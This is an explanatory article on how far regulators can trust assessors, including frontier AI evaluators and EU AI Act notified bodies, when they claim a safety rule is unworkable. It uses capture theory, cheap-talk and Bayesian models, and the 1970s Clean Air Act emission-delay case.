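# Can Independent AI Evaluators Credibly Contest Unworkable Safety Rules?

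## What it means for an independent assessor to say a rule cannot be met

Governments rarely check whether a car, a pacemaker or hiring software obeys the law. They leave much of that work to assessors, which are outside bodies such as test laboratories, certifiers and audit firms that check whether a product, company or system meets a requirement. An AI evaluator is an assessor that examines AI systems or their developers. Because assessors apply rules every day, they find out where the rules fail. For example, a rule may set a limit too low for any instrument to detect, or a deadline that arrives before there is an agreed test. An assessor makes an infeasibility objection when it tells the rule-maker that nobody can meet a requirement, that nobody can verify it, or that nobody can meet it by its deadline.

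If the rule-maker accepts the objection, it may relax or delay the rule for the companies being assessed. In many industries, those companies also choose and pay the assessor. Can the assessor's objection still be credible?

The regulator often lacks the knowledge to judge the advice on its own. *Seeking Truth for Power* (Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson, 2004) treats the way agencies get information from industry as a strategic game. The best source on what a technology can do, and at what cost, is often the firm the agency means to regulate, and firms share information selectively to favour themselves. This dependence is worst when a law ties its standard to what existing technology can achieve, because whoever estimates feasibility then comes close to setting the standard.

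Evidence on how much firms exaggerate the cost of rules is limited. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, compared regulators' cost forecasts with later costs for 25 environmental and workplace-safety rules. The forecasts were too high for 12 rules and too low for 6. An earlier study that they review, by the consultants Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett, found that industry overestimated costs somewhat more than the government did. In the most commonly cited example, early industry estimates for removing sulphur dioxide ran as high as $1,500 a ton, but by 1999 permits to emit a ton traded at about $150. Bluffing may not explain the whole gap. Firms may fail to foresee the cheaper methods they will find once they have to look, and comparisons in this case often confuse marginal with average costs. An assessor has less reason to bluff than a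 manufacturer does, but it can also fail to foresee cheaper methods because it works with existing products.

### Who the assessors are

Assessors hold part of the technical knowledge that regulators lack, and their stake differs from the companies'. Both vary with the kind of assessor.

| Assessor | Who appoints it | Who pays | What it sees that a regulator usually does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test laboratory | The manufacturer, or an agency that commissions tests | Whoever orders the test | How products behave under the test, and how much repeated results vary |
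| Notified body (a certifier under EU product law) | A member state designates it; the manufacturer usually picks among those designated | The manufacturer, usually | Technical files and quality systems from competing firms |
| Audit firm | Usually the company under audit | Usually the same company | Internal records and controls |
| Frontier model evaluator | The AI developer, by private contract, or a government | Sometimes the developer, otherwise grants or public money | Model behaviour under specialist tests, sometimes before release |

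Under the EU's AI Act, the 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, national authorities may designate an independent assessor, or "notified body", only if it meets conditions of competence and independence (*Recital 126*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). Even so, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) note in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that scholars have criticised the Act for entrusting assessments to private bodies under contract to the companies they assess. Jacobs and colleagues work for Germany's national accreditation body, which supervises such assessors, so they know the arrangement from the inside and have some interest in its reputation.

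Evaluators of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, depend on developers for access as well as fees. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, reported that at the end of 2025 most of these evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. A few got early or privileged access, typically under confidential contracts, and that access depended on the developer's goodwill. Even an evaluator that refuses all payment may therefore risk losing access if it annoys the developer.

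Assessors have an advantage over both regulators and individual companies because they see several competitors at once. Brundage and colleagues count this among the benefits of outside auditing, since an auditor with many clients can spot patterns and make direct comparisons. This is especially useful for judging claims that a rule cannot be met. If nine manufacturers say that nobody can pass a test and a tenth has just passed it, the laboratory that ran the test knows the nine are wrong.

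### Conformity assessment and harmonised standards

In European law, the assessor's work is called conformity assessment, the procedure by which a company or an outside body shows, before a product goes on sale, that the product meets the legal requirements. These requirements are often broad. Since 1985, according to the European Ombudsman, EU legislators have set only "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards organisations write. If a company follows such a standard, authorities presume that its system meets the AI Act requirements the standard covers, under the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*.

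According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, an AI standard creates that presumption only once its reference is published in the EU's Official Journal. Two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, first publish the text. The Commission then reviews it against the Act and submits the reference to the Journal only if it is satisfied.

Whether an outside assessor, known as a notified body, is involved depends on the product. The AI Act puts its heaviest product-safety duties on high-risk AI systems, a category that includes certain software for hiring, education and law enforcement. Jacobs and colleagues explain that providers in those three fields assess their own systems without a notified body. A provider of high-risk biometric systems may choose between self-assessment and a notified body if it has fully applied harmonised standards; if the standards do not exist, it generally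 must use a notified body. Late standards therefore send more of these providers to notified bodies while those bodies have no agreed standard to check against. AI built into machinery or medical devices follows the procedure for that product. Jacobs and colleagues completed their analysis before the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July.

### Four kinds of infeasibility

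Someone who says a rule can't be met may mean that no equipment achieves the required result, or that the equipment exists but costs too much. Lawyers call the first technological infeasibility and the second economic infeasibility, and objectors easily shift from one claim to the other. Apart from cost, an assessor may mean any of four things.

Sometimes no known technique meets the requirement. For example, a rule might require all AI-written text to be marked so that anyone can reliably detect it, but *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) describes reliable watermarking, especially of text, as heavily disputed. Research may yet solve that problem, but it cannot remove a mathematical limit. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) describes a trade-off between how simple an explanation of a model is and how much error it contains. Only some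 combinations are achievable for each model, so a regulation that demands a very simple and very accurate explanation may demand something that does not exist. A rule requiring "full explainability" with no stated tolerance for error has this problem, which a rule-maker can address by specifying the tolerance.

In other cases a company might well comply, but no test can show whether it has. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI developers. At the highest, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but they judge the top two levels not yet feasible. A law that required auditors to certify that a developer had hidden nothing important would therefore require a finding that nobody can now make. Many requirements fall between checkable and uncheckable. *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (Shen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) examines two public-sector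 procurement checklists and separates the requirements experts could already vet from those that better techniques should make it possible to vet and those that need help from other disciplines. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) lists stochastic behaviour among the obstacles to AI standards. A system may answer the same question differently on two occasions, so one good answer proves little.

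A requirement can also be sound but take effect too early to be met. The AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for its article on harmonised standards, but the Commission expected the first standards only at some point in 2026 and would still have to review them. This kind of objection is the easiest to check, because it involves comparing dates.

Lastly, there may be too few qualified people to do the checking. A law requiring a deep outside audit of every new frontier model would run into this shortage immediately. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, reports that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments of such models. Its claim calls for some caution, because its members would be the ones audited. But Brundage and colleagues, several of whom work at organisations that assess AI and so stand to gain from more auditing,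 also want the supply of auditors to grow rapidly. Guha and colleagues add that no United States agency was well placed or resourced to do the work itself. They class such gaps as problems of "institutional feasibility", separate from what technology allows.

An assessor can speak with more authority on some of the four than on others. It knows first-hand whether a test gives stable results and how long its own queue is. It is less reliable on whether a technique exists, because it sees what companies submit but knows less about what they could build if they had to.

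### What a finding of infeasibility leaves open

Suppose the objection is correct. It still does not tell the regulator what to do.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Union Electric Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976) shows how separate the two questions can be. An electric utility ran three coal-fired plants around St. Louis under a Missouri plan that limited sulphur dioxide, and the state had given it one-year exemptions. After some of these expired, the federal agency notified the company that it was in violation. The company went to court, arguing that economic and technological difficulties made compliance impossible. The justices ruled against it unanimously, without deciding whether it was right about the difficulties. They held that Congress had meant the agency to disregard such claims when it approved a state's plan. The law was supposed to force companies to develop controls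 that then looked infeasible, and a Senate committee had written that existing polluters should meet the standard "or be closed down".

The Court still allowed a company to plead infeasibility while the state was drafting its plan, in a request for an exemption, or in mitigation when the agency enforced the rule. Two justices also doubted that Congress would have been so inflexible if it had recognised that closing a city's power station might harm public health more than the sulphur did.

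A regulator who learns that developers cannot show that an AI system is safe has a similar range of choices. It can relax the rule, for example by stating how much error an explanation may contain. It can delay the rule until a standard or a test is ready. It can replace the rule with a duty that people can carry out, such as the adverse event reporting that Guha and colleagues favour, which alerts the government to harms as they emerge. Or it can forbid the activity until someone finds a way to show that it is safe. The burden of proof also matters, because without a test, a product stays off the market if the developer must prove it safe before selling it, but can be sold if the government must prove it dangerous before intervening.

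Companies will usually prefer that a rule be relaxed or delayed. But an assessor that recommends postponing a rule because no test exists is going beyond its technical evidence.

### Broker, advocate and proxy

Pielke (2007), in *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, the closing chapter of *The Honest Broker*, distinguishes the roles experts can play when they advise on policy. Pielke summarizes them in a later online essay with the same title. A science arbiter answers factual questions, which is close to an assessor's ordinary job. An issue advocate tries to narrow the choice, often to one preferred outcome. An honest broker sets out the options, or adds to them, and leaves the choice to the decision-maker. Pielke thinks democracy needs open advocacy but objects to stealth advocacy, in which an expert presses for an outcome while claiming only to report the science.

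An industry proxy is an assessor that resembles a stealth advocate, except that its public positions follow the interests of the companies it assesses, whatever the evidence. It need not be lying, or even aware of the pattern. When a trade association asks for a delay on its members' behalf, the regulator can recognize the request as advocacy and discount it. This is harder when a certifier presents the same request as a technical finding. European law covers only the plainer cases. The AI Act's *Article 31 requirements relating to notified bodies* bar a notified body from representing companies that design or market high-risk systems, and from activities that might compromise its independence of judgement. A certifier that speaks in its own name is not representing its clients, even if its position helps all of them.

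The New Atlantis' *Devaluing Science*, a review of Pielke's book, describes the honest broker as having no stake in the outcome. Almost no assessor meets that standard, since a change in the rules changes its workload and income. In his essay, Pielke emphasises conduct, specifically whether the adviser clarifies the range of possible action. This is the more useful test for people who must earn a living from the industry they examine. Pielke also doubts that individuals can do the job well in heated disputes and would rather give it to committees with recognised authority.

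Five questions help to tell the roles apart in a real dispute: who objected; whether the evidence was the assessor's own results or figures that companies supplied; what stake the objector had in fees, access or future business; which of the possible responses the rule-maker chose; and how the objection looks in hindsight. The last is the hardest to answer. If a regulator accepts an objection and drops the rule, nobody tries to comply, so the objection is never tested. Harrington and colleagues observed that even when a rule survives, agencies have neither a mandate nor much incentive to compare the forecast with the result.

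## When a regulator should believe the objection

Political scientists have a model of an assessor's position between a regulator and a company, and economists have models of how much to believe an adviser who has something to gain. A regulator can use these models together to weigh an objection that a rule is unworkable before anyone knows whether the objection is right.

### Regulator, intermediary and target

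*Theorizing regulatory intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) adds a third party to the usual scholarly account of regulation, in which one party makes rules and another obeys them. The regulator tries to change the behaviour of a target, often a company, through an intermediary, which is any actor that works directly or indirectly with the regulator to do so. Certifiers, credit rating agencies and campaign groups can all be intermediaries, and some have no contract with anyone. For example, a regulator that makes companies publish information may be counting on activists to use it against those companies.

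Regulators turn to intermediaries for things they lack. Abbott and colleagues list operational capacity (including access to the companies), expertise, independence and legitimacy. How much of each an intermediary has depends on the task. A laboratory may be independent enough to measure exhaust fumes but not to advise on how strict the limit should be.

Companies also complain directly to the regulator, and intermediaries report what they have learned from applying the rules, such as where the wording is ambiguous, what they cannot monitor, and what would work better. Intermediaries pass on companies' complaints too, and may filter them, which makes the complaints more useful and shields the regulator from direct pressure. A complaint may carry more weight because it comes through an independent body, but the intermediary can also alter it to suit itself. An objection that a rule is infeasible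 is feedback of this kind, and the regulator may not be able to tell how much of it came from a client.

Assessors often become advisers on the rules without anyone giving them that job. Brès, Mena and Salles-Djelic (2019), in *Exploring the formal and informal roles of regulatory intermediaries*, classify what intermediaries do by whether an authority has endorsed it and whether explicit rules govern it. The work is "formal" when it has both, as when an accredited auditor follows a written protocol; "interpretive" when an authority endorses it but leaves its content open; "alternative" when it is organised and codified but lacks official backing; and "emergent" when it has neither backing nor written rules. The same body can move between these roles. Auditors who certify fisheries for the Marine Stewardship Council, a private sustainable-fishing scheme, have a formal job, but doing it made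 them experts on the Council's rules, and they began to influence how the Council revised them. Brès and colleagues suggest that informal roles like this may matter more than the formal ones.

Safeguards designed for auditing may not cover the advice that auditors give governments. Brès and colleagues describe a study by Fransen and LeBaron of large audit firms that began as service providers in international labour regulation and came to advise governments on forced labour. The firms favoured non-binding rules and a larger role for business, and they gave their advice without public scrutiny or liability. Another intermediary, FracFocus, looked more official than it was. It is a website with strong ties to the oil and gas industry, where drilling companies can disclose the chemicals they use in fracking. Its design resembled a government site, and 22 of the 24 American states that regulated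 such disclosure endorsed it.

Researchers have begun to apply the model to the EU's notified bodies. *The gatekeeping role of notified bodies in the AI Act* (2025) treats them as both gatekeepers and regulatory intermediaries. Sierra (2026), in *Governance by and of Intermediaries in the European Regime of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that AI providers remain legally responsible for compliance, while the system's credibility depends heavily on how competent, independent and accountable the notified bodies are. Sierra calls the arrangements for holding these bodies to account thin and fragmented, and proposes to test whether interests, institutions or ideas explain why the EU relied on the bodies anyway.

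### Routes of capture

Abbott and colleagues define capture as one regulatory actor dominating another and restricting its autonomy. This is broader than the usual meaning, in which a company gets a regulator to serve the company's interests. An independent intermediary can make the usual kind of capture harder by monitoring both the company and the regulator and exposing misconduct.

But a company that dominates its assessor can also get the assessor to recommend rule changes that the company wants. Where certifiers compete and companies choose among them, a company needs to capture only one. Abbott and colleagues add that when intermediaries interpret a rule differently, companies may claim that compliance is too costly or even impossible. Companies that shop around for a lenient assessor may therefore help create the inconsistency behind such claims.

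An intermediary can also capture the regulator, because it often understands better than the regulator what needs to change. Auditors, standards bodies and lawyers may push for rules that increase demand for their services while claiming the rules would strengthen enforcement.

A regulator can also capture an intermediary. It may set one up to create an illusion of action or to distract from its own failings. An assessor in that position might keep quiet about a rule it knows does not work. Abbott and colleagues do not think such control is always bad, since it can keep powerful companies from taking over the intermediary.

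A true complaint can still serve a private interest. *Private regulatory capture via harmonization* (2019) examines intermediaries linked to global retailers. As Brès and colleagues summarise the case, suppliers complained of "audit fatigue" because so many codes of conduct applied to them, and the retailers used this frustration to promote bodies that would harmonise the codes. Harmonisation suited the retailers, even if the suppliers' complaints were true. It made the codes look interchangeable, which reduced the value of the stricter ones.

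In *Enriching the RIT framework* (2017), Abbott and colleagues trace capture partly to intermediaries' own goals and origins, and stress that it matters who selects them (RIT stands for regulator, intermediary and target). A regulator should therefore find out who chose the assessor before weighing what the assessor says.

### What a biased adviser can still convey

Economists call a message "cheap talk" if it costs nothing to send and the receiver cannot check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how much such a message can convey when the sender knows more than the receiver and wants a different outcome.

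Suppose a laboratory knows the lowest pollution limit that factories can meet, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the regulator thinks every value equally likely. The regulator wants to set the limit at exactly that value, but the laboratory wants it 10 points looser to please its clients. If the regulator believed the laboratory's number, the laboratory would add 10. Expecting this, the regulator would subtract 10, so the laboratory would add 20, and soon the regulator would learn nothing from exact numbers.

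A vaguer message can still be credible. If the laboratory can say only "below 30" or "above 30", the regulator can set the limit at the midpoint of the reported range, 15 or 65. When the true value is exactly 30, the laboratory would like a limit of 40, which is 25 points from either, so it has no preference between them. It prefers 15 for any lower value and 65 for any higher value, so it has no reason to lie.

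Sobel and Crawford proved that, in equilibrium, the sender reports only which band the truth falls in. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrected part of the proof and confirmed the theorem. Under further assumptions, the receiver does better as the two sides' preferences become more similar. In the pollution example, if the laboratory wants the limit only 2 points looser, it can credibly distinguish up to five bands. At 10 points it can distinguish two, and at 25 or more the regulator learns nothing. An assessor with a moderate stake may therefore be believable when it says that a limit is far out of reach, but not when it names the exact achievable limit.

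Often the regulator faces a yes-or-no question, such as whether to keep a rule. *Learning and signalling by advisor selection* (Letterie and Swank, 1997) models this kind of choice. Suppose a strict rule has a hidden value somewhere between −10 and +10, and the regulator adds 4 points because it favours strict rules. An adviser who knows the hidden value dislikes such rules and subtracts 3 points, so it calls the rule bad whenever the hidden value is below 3. If the regulator hears "bad", it estimates the hidden value at −3.5, the midpoint between −10 and 3. Adding its own 4 points gives 0.5, which is still positive, so the regulator keeps the rule, as it would have done without the advice.

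Now suppose the adviser likes strict rules even more than the regulator does, and adds 6 points to the rule's value. The adviser calls the rule bad only if the hidden value is below −6. The regulator then estimates the value at −8 and drops the rule.

Advice is most persuasive when it goes against the adviser's known leaning. Letterie and Swank built their model on a 1985 paper by Calvert, who assumed only that the decision-maker maximises utility and that knowledge and advice are imperfect. In *When biased advice is a good thing*, Myers (1998) concludes from Calvert's work that a biased adviser's unexpected recommendation can warn a leader of harm in a way that a neutral adviser cannot, and applies this idea to three foreign policy decisions.

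Newspaper endorsements show a similar pattern. Knight and Chiang (2008), in *Media Bias and Influence*, found that endorsements of Democratic candidates influenced voters less when they came from left-leaning papers than from neutral or right-leaning ones, and that the reverse was true for Republicans. According to Brown University (2011), the *New York Times*' endorsement of Al Gore in 2000 persuaded less than 1% of its readers to switch, while surprising endorsements in the *Chicago Sun-Times* and the *Denver Post* had the largest effects. Regulators have more expertise than newspaper readers and more time to question the adviser, so the size of the effect may be different for them.

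Regulators need not look for the most biased adviser. In Letterie and Swank's model, the most informative adviser has exactly the same leaning as the decision-maker. But if the decision-maker must also persuade a sceptical parliament, it may do better with an adviser whose views are closer to parliament's. A regulator that wants to relax a rule despite a safety-minded legislature therefore has reason to cite an assessor known for supporting strict rules.

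The better-informed adviser is often also the more biased one. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult this adviser, a less informed ally, or both. As the informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may first stop consulting the ally to keep the informed adviser truthful. If the bias grows further, the leader replaces the informed adviser instead.

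An assessor can escape some of these limits by handing over evidence that the regulator can check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with "verifiable disclosure", in which people can withhold information but cannot lie. A laboratory that submits raw test results is close to verifiable disclosure, although it may leave out inconvenient ones. Milgrom and Roberts, in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that a sophisticated decision-maker who knows which variables matter and what the adviser wants may not need to hear from a rival adviser. Such a regulator can ask for the missing results and treat a refusal as a sign that they weaken the laboratory's case. Competition between interested parties is not generally enough for an unsophisticated or poorly informed decision-maker, so a regulator without technical staff cannot count on finding the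 truth just by hearing from both an industry laboratory and its critics.

### Putting numbers on an objection

Bayes' rule shows how much an objection should change a regulator's mind. Suppose the regulator starts with a 30% belief that a rule is infeasible. Out of 1,000 such rules, 300 would be infeasible and 700 feasible. An honest assessor with good but imperfect tests objects to 90% of the infeasible rules, which is 270, and to 10% of the feasible ones, which is 70. It is right in 270 of its 340 objections, or about 79%:

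P(infeasible | objection) = (0.90 × 0.30) / (0.90 × 0.30 + 0.10 × 0.70) ≈ 0.79

The table compares this assessor with an industry proxy and with an assessor that earns money from strict rules. All the objection rates are invented for illustration.

| Assessor | Infeasible rules it objects to | Feasible rules it objects to | Chance the rule is infeasible if it objects | Chance the rule is infeasible if it stays silent |
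|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest assessor | 90% | 10% | 79% | 5% |
| Industry proxy | 95% | 80% | 34% | 10% |
| Assessor that earns money from strict rules | 50% | 2% | 91% | 18% |

The proxy objects to more of the infeasible rules than the honest assessor does, but its objection is weak evidence that a rule is infeasible because it objects to most feasible rules too. The strength of the evidence depends on the rate of objection to infeasible rules divided by the rate of objection to feasible ones. This ratio is 9 for the honest assessor, about 1.2 for the proxy and 25 for the assessor that profits from strict rules.

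That last assessor is very convincing when it objects, but its silence is less reassuring. It stays silent on half of the infeasible rules, so when it doesn't object, the regulator should still put the chance of infeasibility at about 18%, compared with about 5% when the honest assessor doesn't object.

Whether 79% is high enough to act on depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose dropping a workable rule would do four times as much harm as keeping an unworkable one. The regulator should then drop the rule only if it is more than 80% sure the rule is unworkable. The honest assessor's objection falls just short of that threshold, so the regulator might commission another test.

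The regulator may not know whether an assessor is honest or a proxy. If it thinks the two are equally likely, an objection raises the probability that the rule is infeasible to only about 47%. Because proxies object more often than honest assessors, the objection also raises the probability that the assessor is a proxy from 50% to about 71%. An honest assessor that wants to appear independent therefore has a reason to withhold a valid objection.

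A proxy has a reason to sound honest, because a regulator who believes it may not consult anyone else. Thordal-Le Quement's *The (Human) Sampler's Curses* models a decision-maker who consults experts one after another without knowing which are biased. The biased experts imitate unbiased ones to discourage further consultation. As a result, the decision-maker can end up worse off when there are more experts, when experts are more trustworthy, or when they are easier to consult.

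### Three biases

Assessors can lean in three directions, and only one of them is towards the client.

The most familiar bias favours paying clients. If a company can take its business elsewhere, an assessor has a reason to support its complaints, even weak ones. This pushes the assessor towards the proxy's row in the table. Abbott and colleagues note that professional standards, concern for reputation, accreditation and compulsory rotation may reduce the risk.

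Assessors also benefit from rules that require more testing. This makes them slow to criticise strict rules, and more credible when they do. But it can also lead them to object to a rule because it creates work they don't want. According to Abbott and colleagues, inspection firms prefer checking documents to visiting sites, because document checks cost less and give more consistent results, so they urge regulators to adopt requirements that they can audit on paper. An inspection firm may be correct when it says that nobody can verify a rule's real-world effects and recommends a paperwork requirement instead, but it is also recommending the kind of work it prefers.

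Finally, assessors have reason to resist duties and liability that fall on themselves. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose in *Governing Through the Cloud* that companies supplying computing power for AI should keep records on their customers, verify some of their activities and sometimes cut them off. They conclude that these companies could probably identify a large training run and measure its computing power, but could not verify the type of training data without direct access to the customer's code and data. A cloud company that told a legislature it could not verify the type of data would be arguing against a duty of its own. The claim is more believable from Heim and colleagues, who work at universities and research institutes and would not have to do the checking.

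These biases can conflict on the same rule. A law might require an outside laboratory to test every update to a chatbot within five days, and to pay damages if it misses a serious fault. A laboratory would oppose testing every update if it wanted to please its clients, but support it if it wanted more work. Almost any laboratory would oppose the damages, and many would want more than five days. The regulator should therefore ask for separate evidence on each part of the law, because a laboratory that is credible on one part may have a strong stake in another.

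According to Citeline's *Notified Bodies Group*, Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, warned that proposed EU rules on AI could force manufacturers, regulators and notified bodies to duplicate work. Extra assessments might have brought its members more fees, which makes the objection more credible. But the objection also suited their clients and would have spared the members a burden. Taylor (2025), in *Euro Roundup*, reported that Team-NB also warned in 2025 that a shortage of organisations to review AI devices could hinder the AI Act. Bodies already in the market have little commercial reason to invite competitors, though a shortage is also a good argument for delay. The members' commercial interests alone don't settle how much a regulator should believe either warning.

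### Reputation, repeated dealings and shared outlook

The calculations above treat each objection as a single event, but assessors usually deal with the same regulators and companies for years. *AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher, 2026) reviews the theory that reputation keeps auditors and similar firms honest. In this theory, the reputation an auditor builds across many clients is worth more than anything it could gain by misrepresenting one of them. Critics reply that market participants often cannot tell when an auditor has failed, and that one client's fees may outweigh the damage to the auditor's reputation. Some firms, or individuals within them, may do better by becoming known for accommodating management.

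Reputation is an especially weak check on infeasibility objections, because a false objection that succeeds prevents the test that would expose it. The regulator can still learn something from how often an assessor objects. At the rates in the table, an honest assessor would object to about 34% of rules and a proxy to about 85%. Objecting to eight out of ten rules would strongly suggest that an assessor is a proxy, unless the rules were unusually bad. But a proxy could avoid detection by accepting minor rules and saving its objections for the ones its clients care about most.

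Assessors can also be wrong without favouring anyone. Engineers who test a product may have trained alongside those who design it, or worked for the same firms. If everyone in the field believes that a technique cannot work, an assessor may sincerely report that it cannot. Fransen and LeBaron's audit firms, which Brès and colleagues describe as having a business-oriented mindset, may have sincerely believed that non-binding rules worked better.

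Agreement between assessors is less informative when they share an outlook. One honest assessor's objection raises the chance that the rule is infeasible from 30% to 79%, and a second raises it to about 97% if the two assessors' errors are independent. If both rely on the same mistaken assumption or faulty instrument, the second objection adds nothing and the chance stays at 79%. Before treating the second objection as confirmation, the regulator should check whether that assessor ran its own test.

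## Expert panels on United States car emission rules, 1970 to 1996

A government that trusts neither the companies nor the assessors they pay can appoint its own experts. In 1970, the United States Congress ordered carmakers to cut pollution by about 90%. It gave the National Academy of Sciences, a private society of scientists that advises the government, a part in deciding whether carmakers could have more time. In 1995, California similarly asked four experts about batteries for the electric cars it had ordered companies to sell. Regulators granted a delay in both cases.

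### The Academy's part in the Clean Air Act

Earlier federal laws had tied car emission limits to what existing technology could do, and progress was slow. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers, alleging that they had conspired to delay pollution controls. The case was settled. Congress took a different approach in its 1970 amendments to the Clean Air Act, which required 1975 models to emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (mostly unburned fuel) than the rules allowed for 1970 models. A similar cut in nitrogen oxides was due a year later. Such rules are called technology-forcing because the government sets the limit first and companies must then develop the means to meet it.

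The only exception Congress allowed was a one-year suspension, which the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could grant only if four conditions held: the delay was essential to the public interest; the company had made every good-faith effort to meet the standards; the company had established that effective technology was not available, or had not been available for long enough; and neither the Academy's study nor other information indicated that the technology was available. Judge Leventhal (1973), in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*, called the Academy's conclusion a necessary but not sufficient condition, meaning that the Academy could block a delay but not grant one.

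The Academy chose its own committee members and worked under a contract with EPA that defined the question. A technology counted as feasible if someone could design it, mass-produce it, and keep it within the emission limits for five years or 50,000 miles. Eight panels of consultants visited carmakers, catalyst suppliers, oil companies and government laboratories.

### EPA refuses a delay

The committee reported on 1 January 1972 that the necessary technology was "not available at this time", but that the larger manufacturers might still build cars that qualified for 1975. To do so, they would need fuel with very little lead, and rules that let them replace worn catalysts and average emissions across vehicles. The catalysts sit in a catalytic converter, a device in the exhaust that turns pollutants into less harmful gases. Lead coats the catalyst and stops it working.

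Five companies applied for a suspension that spring, and EPA's administrator, William Ruckelshaus, refused in May. He said they had not shown that the technology was unavailable. The test results did not obviously support him. The companies and their suppliers had supplied data on 500 test cars, of which only one had met both limits, and nobody had driven a car the full 50,000 miles. EPA therefore predicted what the cars would emit by then:

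emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor

Whether a car met the limits depended heavily on the deterioration factor. For Ford, EPA calculated average factors of 0.80 for hydrocarbons and 0.83 for carbon monoxide, which meant that the cars would get cleaner with age. The Academy had used 2.5. Suppose a car emits 0.27 grams of hydrocarbons per mile after 4,000 miles. With EPA's factor, it ends at about 0.22 grams, well under the limit of 0.41, but with the Academy's it ends at about 0.68 and fails.

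General Motors had done little testing of the type of catalyst that EPA thought best. For GM, EPA calculated what cars without converters would emit if they were fitted with converters that had run mostly on Fords.

### International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus

Four of the companies went to the federal appeals court in Washington. Judge Leventhal rejected their argument that a technology had to exist in 1972 to count as "available". He reasoned that EPA could take likely progress into account because carmakers needed about two years to prepare for production and could keep improving their designs in that time.

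The court divided the burden of proof. The companies had to produce test data showing that they could not comply, and they did. To overcome those data with a prediction, EPA had to show that its method was reliable. Leventhal found too many unexplained assumptions, including that Ford's cars would improve with age. The forecast for the three largest companies rested on one Ford, one Chrysler and one hypothetical General Motors car. EPA could disagree with the Academy, but it had to give reasons if it changed the assumptions to reverse the Academy's conclusion.

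Leventhal also weighed the harm that each possible mistake could do. The Academy had estimated that a one-year delay would add little pollution, because 1974 models were already much cleaner than older cars. If EPA wrongly refused a delay, the damage to jobs and the economy could be severe. An EPA official had argued that the agency could correct a mistaken refusal later by relaxing the limits, but could not undo a mistaken delay. Leventhal answered that a late relaxation would put the company that had done most to comply at a disadvantage. Ford seemed to be ahead of General Motors. If General Motors failed and the government relaxed the limits for everyone, Ford would be selling cleaner cars that drove worse than its rivals'.

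This changes how much doubt is enough to justify a delay. If a mistaken refusal does four times as much harm as a mistaken delay, EPA should grant the delay once it sees more than a 20% chance that the industry cannot meet the limits. The ratio is invented. Leventhal gave no numbers, but he held that a mistaken refusal was the greater risk.

Chief Judge David Bazelon agreed with the result but didn't think judges could evaluate matters like "dynamometer extrapolations". He would have required EPA to let the companies challenge its method and cross-examine witnesses before it decided. The court sent the case back in February 1973 and gave EPA 60 days to reconsider, but did not order a suspension.

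### A delay with conditions

Five days after the ruling, the Academy submitted a new report. The Academy's committee now concluded that four types of engine system would pass the 1975 certification tests, and that manufacturers could build enough cars with these systems to meet demand. It still doubted that converters would last in ordinary use. The Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973) reprints the report alongside EPA's second decision.

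EPA had refused a delay when the Academy found the technology unavailable, and it was about to grant one after the Academy found that cars could pass the tests. Ruckelshaus had to explain why the new report did not rule out a delay. He reasoned that the report was not a legally sufficient finding that the technology was available, because a significant number of models might still fail the tests and production might go wrong.

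He could also point out that most of the committee thought a delay might be prudent, though not mainly because the limits were out of reach. Some members feared that carmakers, once committed to converters, would keep making them for years when better engines were coming. A minority replied that only strict enforcement would keep the companies moving, and that the companies might use a delay to refine the same converters.

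EPA's staff had meanwhile rebuilt their forecast to address the court's objections. They estimated, with 95% confidence, that General Motors could meet the limits on at least 93% of its sales, Ford on 55%, American Motors and International Harvester on 26%, and Chrysler on none. That came to at least 66% of the market, which Ruckelshaus considered too little to satisfy demand.

Ruckelshaus's decisive reason, however, was the risk of fitting converters to about ten million cars in the converters' first year of production. General Motors and Ford warned of shortages and assembly faults that could stop their factories. Ruckelshaus wrote that he might have discounted these warnings if they had come only from carmakers. But two firms that made catalysts or their components gave similar warnings, although a delay would cost them sales. They were more believable because they spoke against their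 own interest, like the advisers who argue against their known leaning.

Ruckelshaus granted the suspension in April 1973 and set interim limits that were much stricter than those for 1974.

| Grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide |
|---|---|---|
| Cars with no controls | 8.7 | 87 |
| 1974 national limit | 3.0 | 28 |
| 1975 interim limit, national | 1.5 | 15 |
| 1975 interim limit, California | 0.9 | 9.0 |
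| Limit that Congress had set for 1975 | 0.41 | 3.4 |

He expected the California limits to require converters on every new passenger car sold in the state, about a tenth of national sales. Each company would have to learn to mass-produce converters, but on a scale where mistakes would do less damage.

### How the Academy's findings look in hindsight

In January 1972 the Academy was probably right that nobody yet had a car ready for the 1975 limits. Its finding was about timing, one of the four kinds of infeasibility, and it held for about a year.

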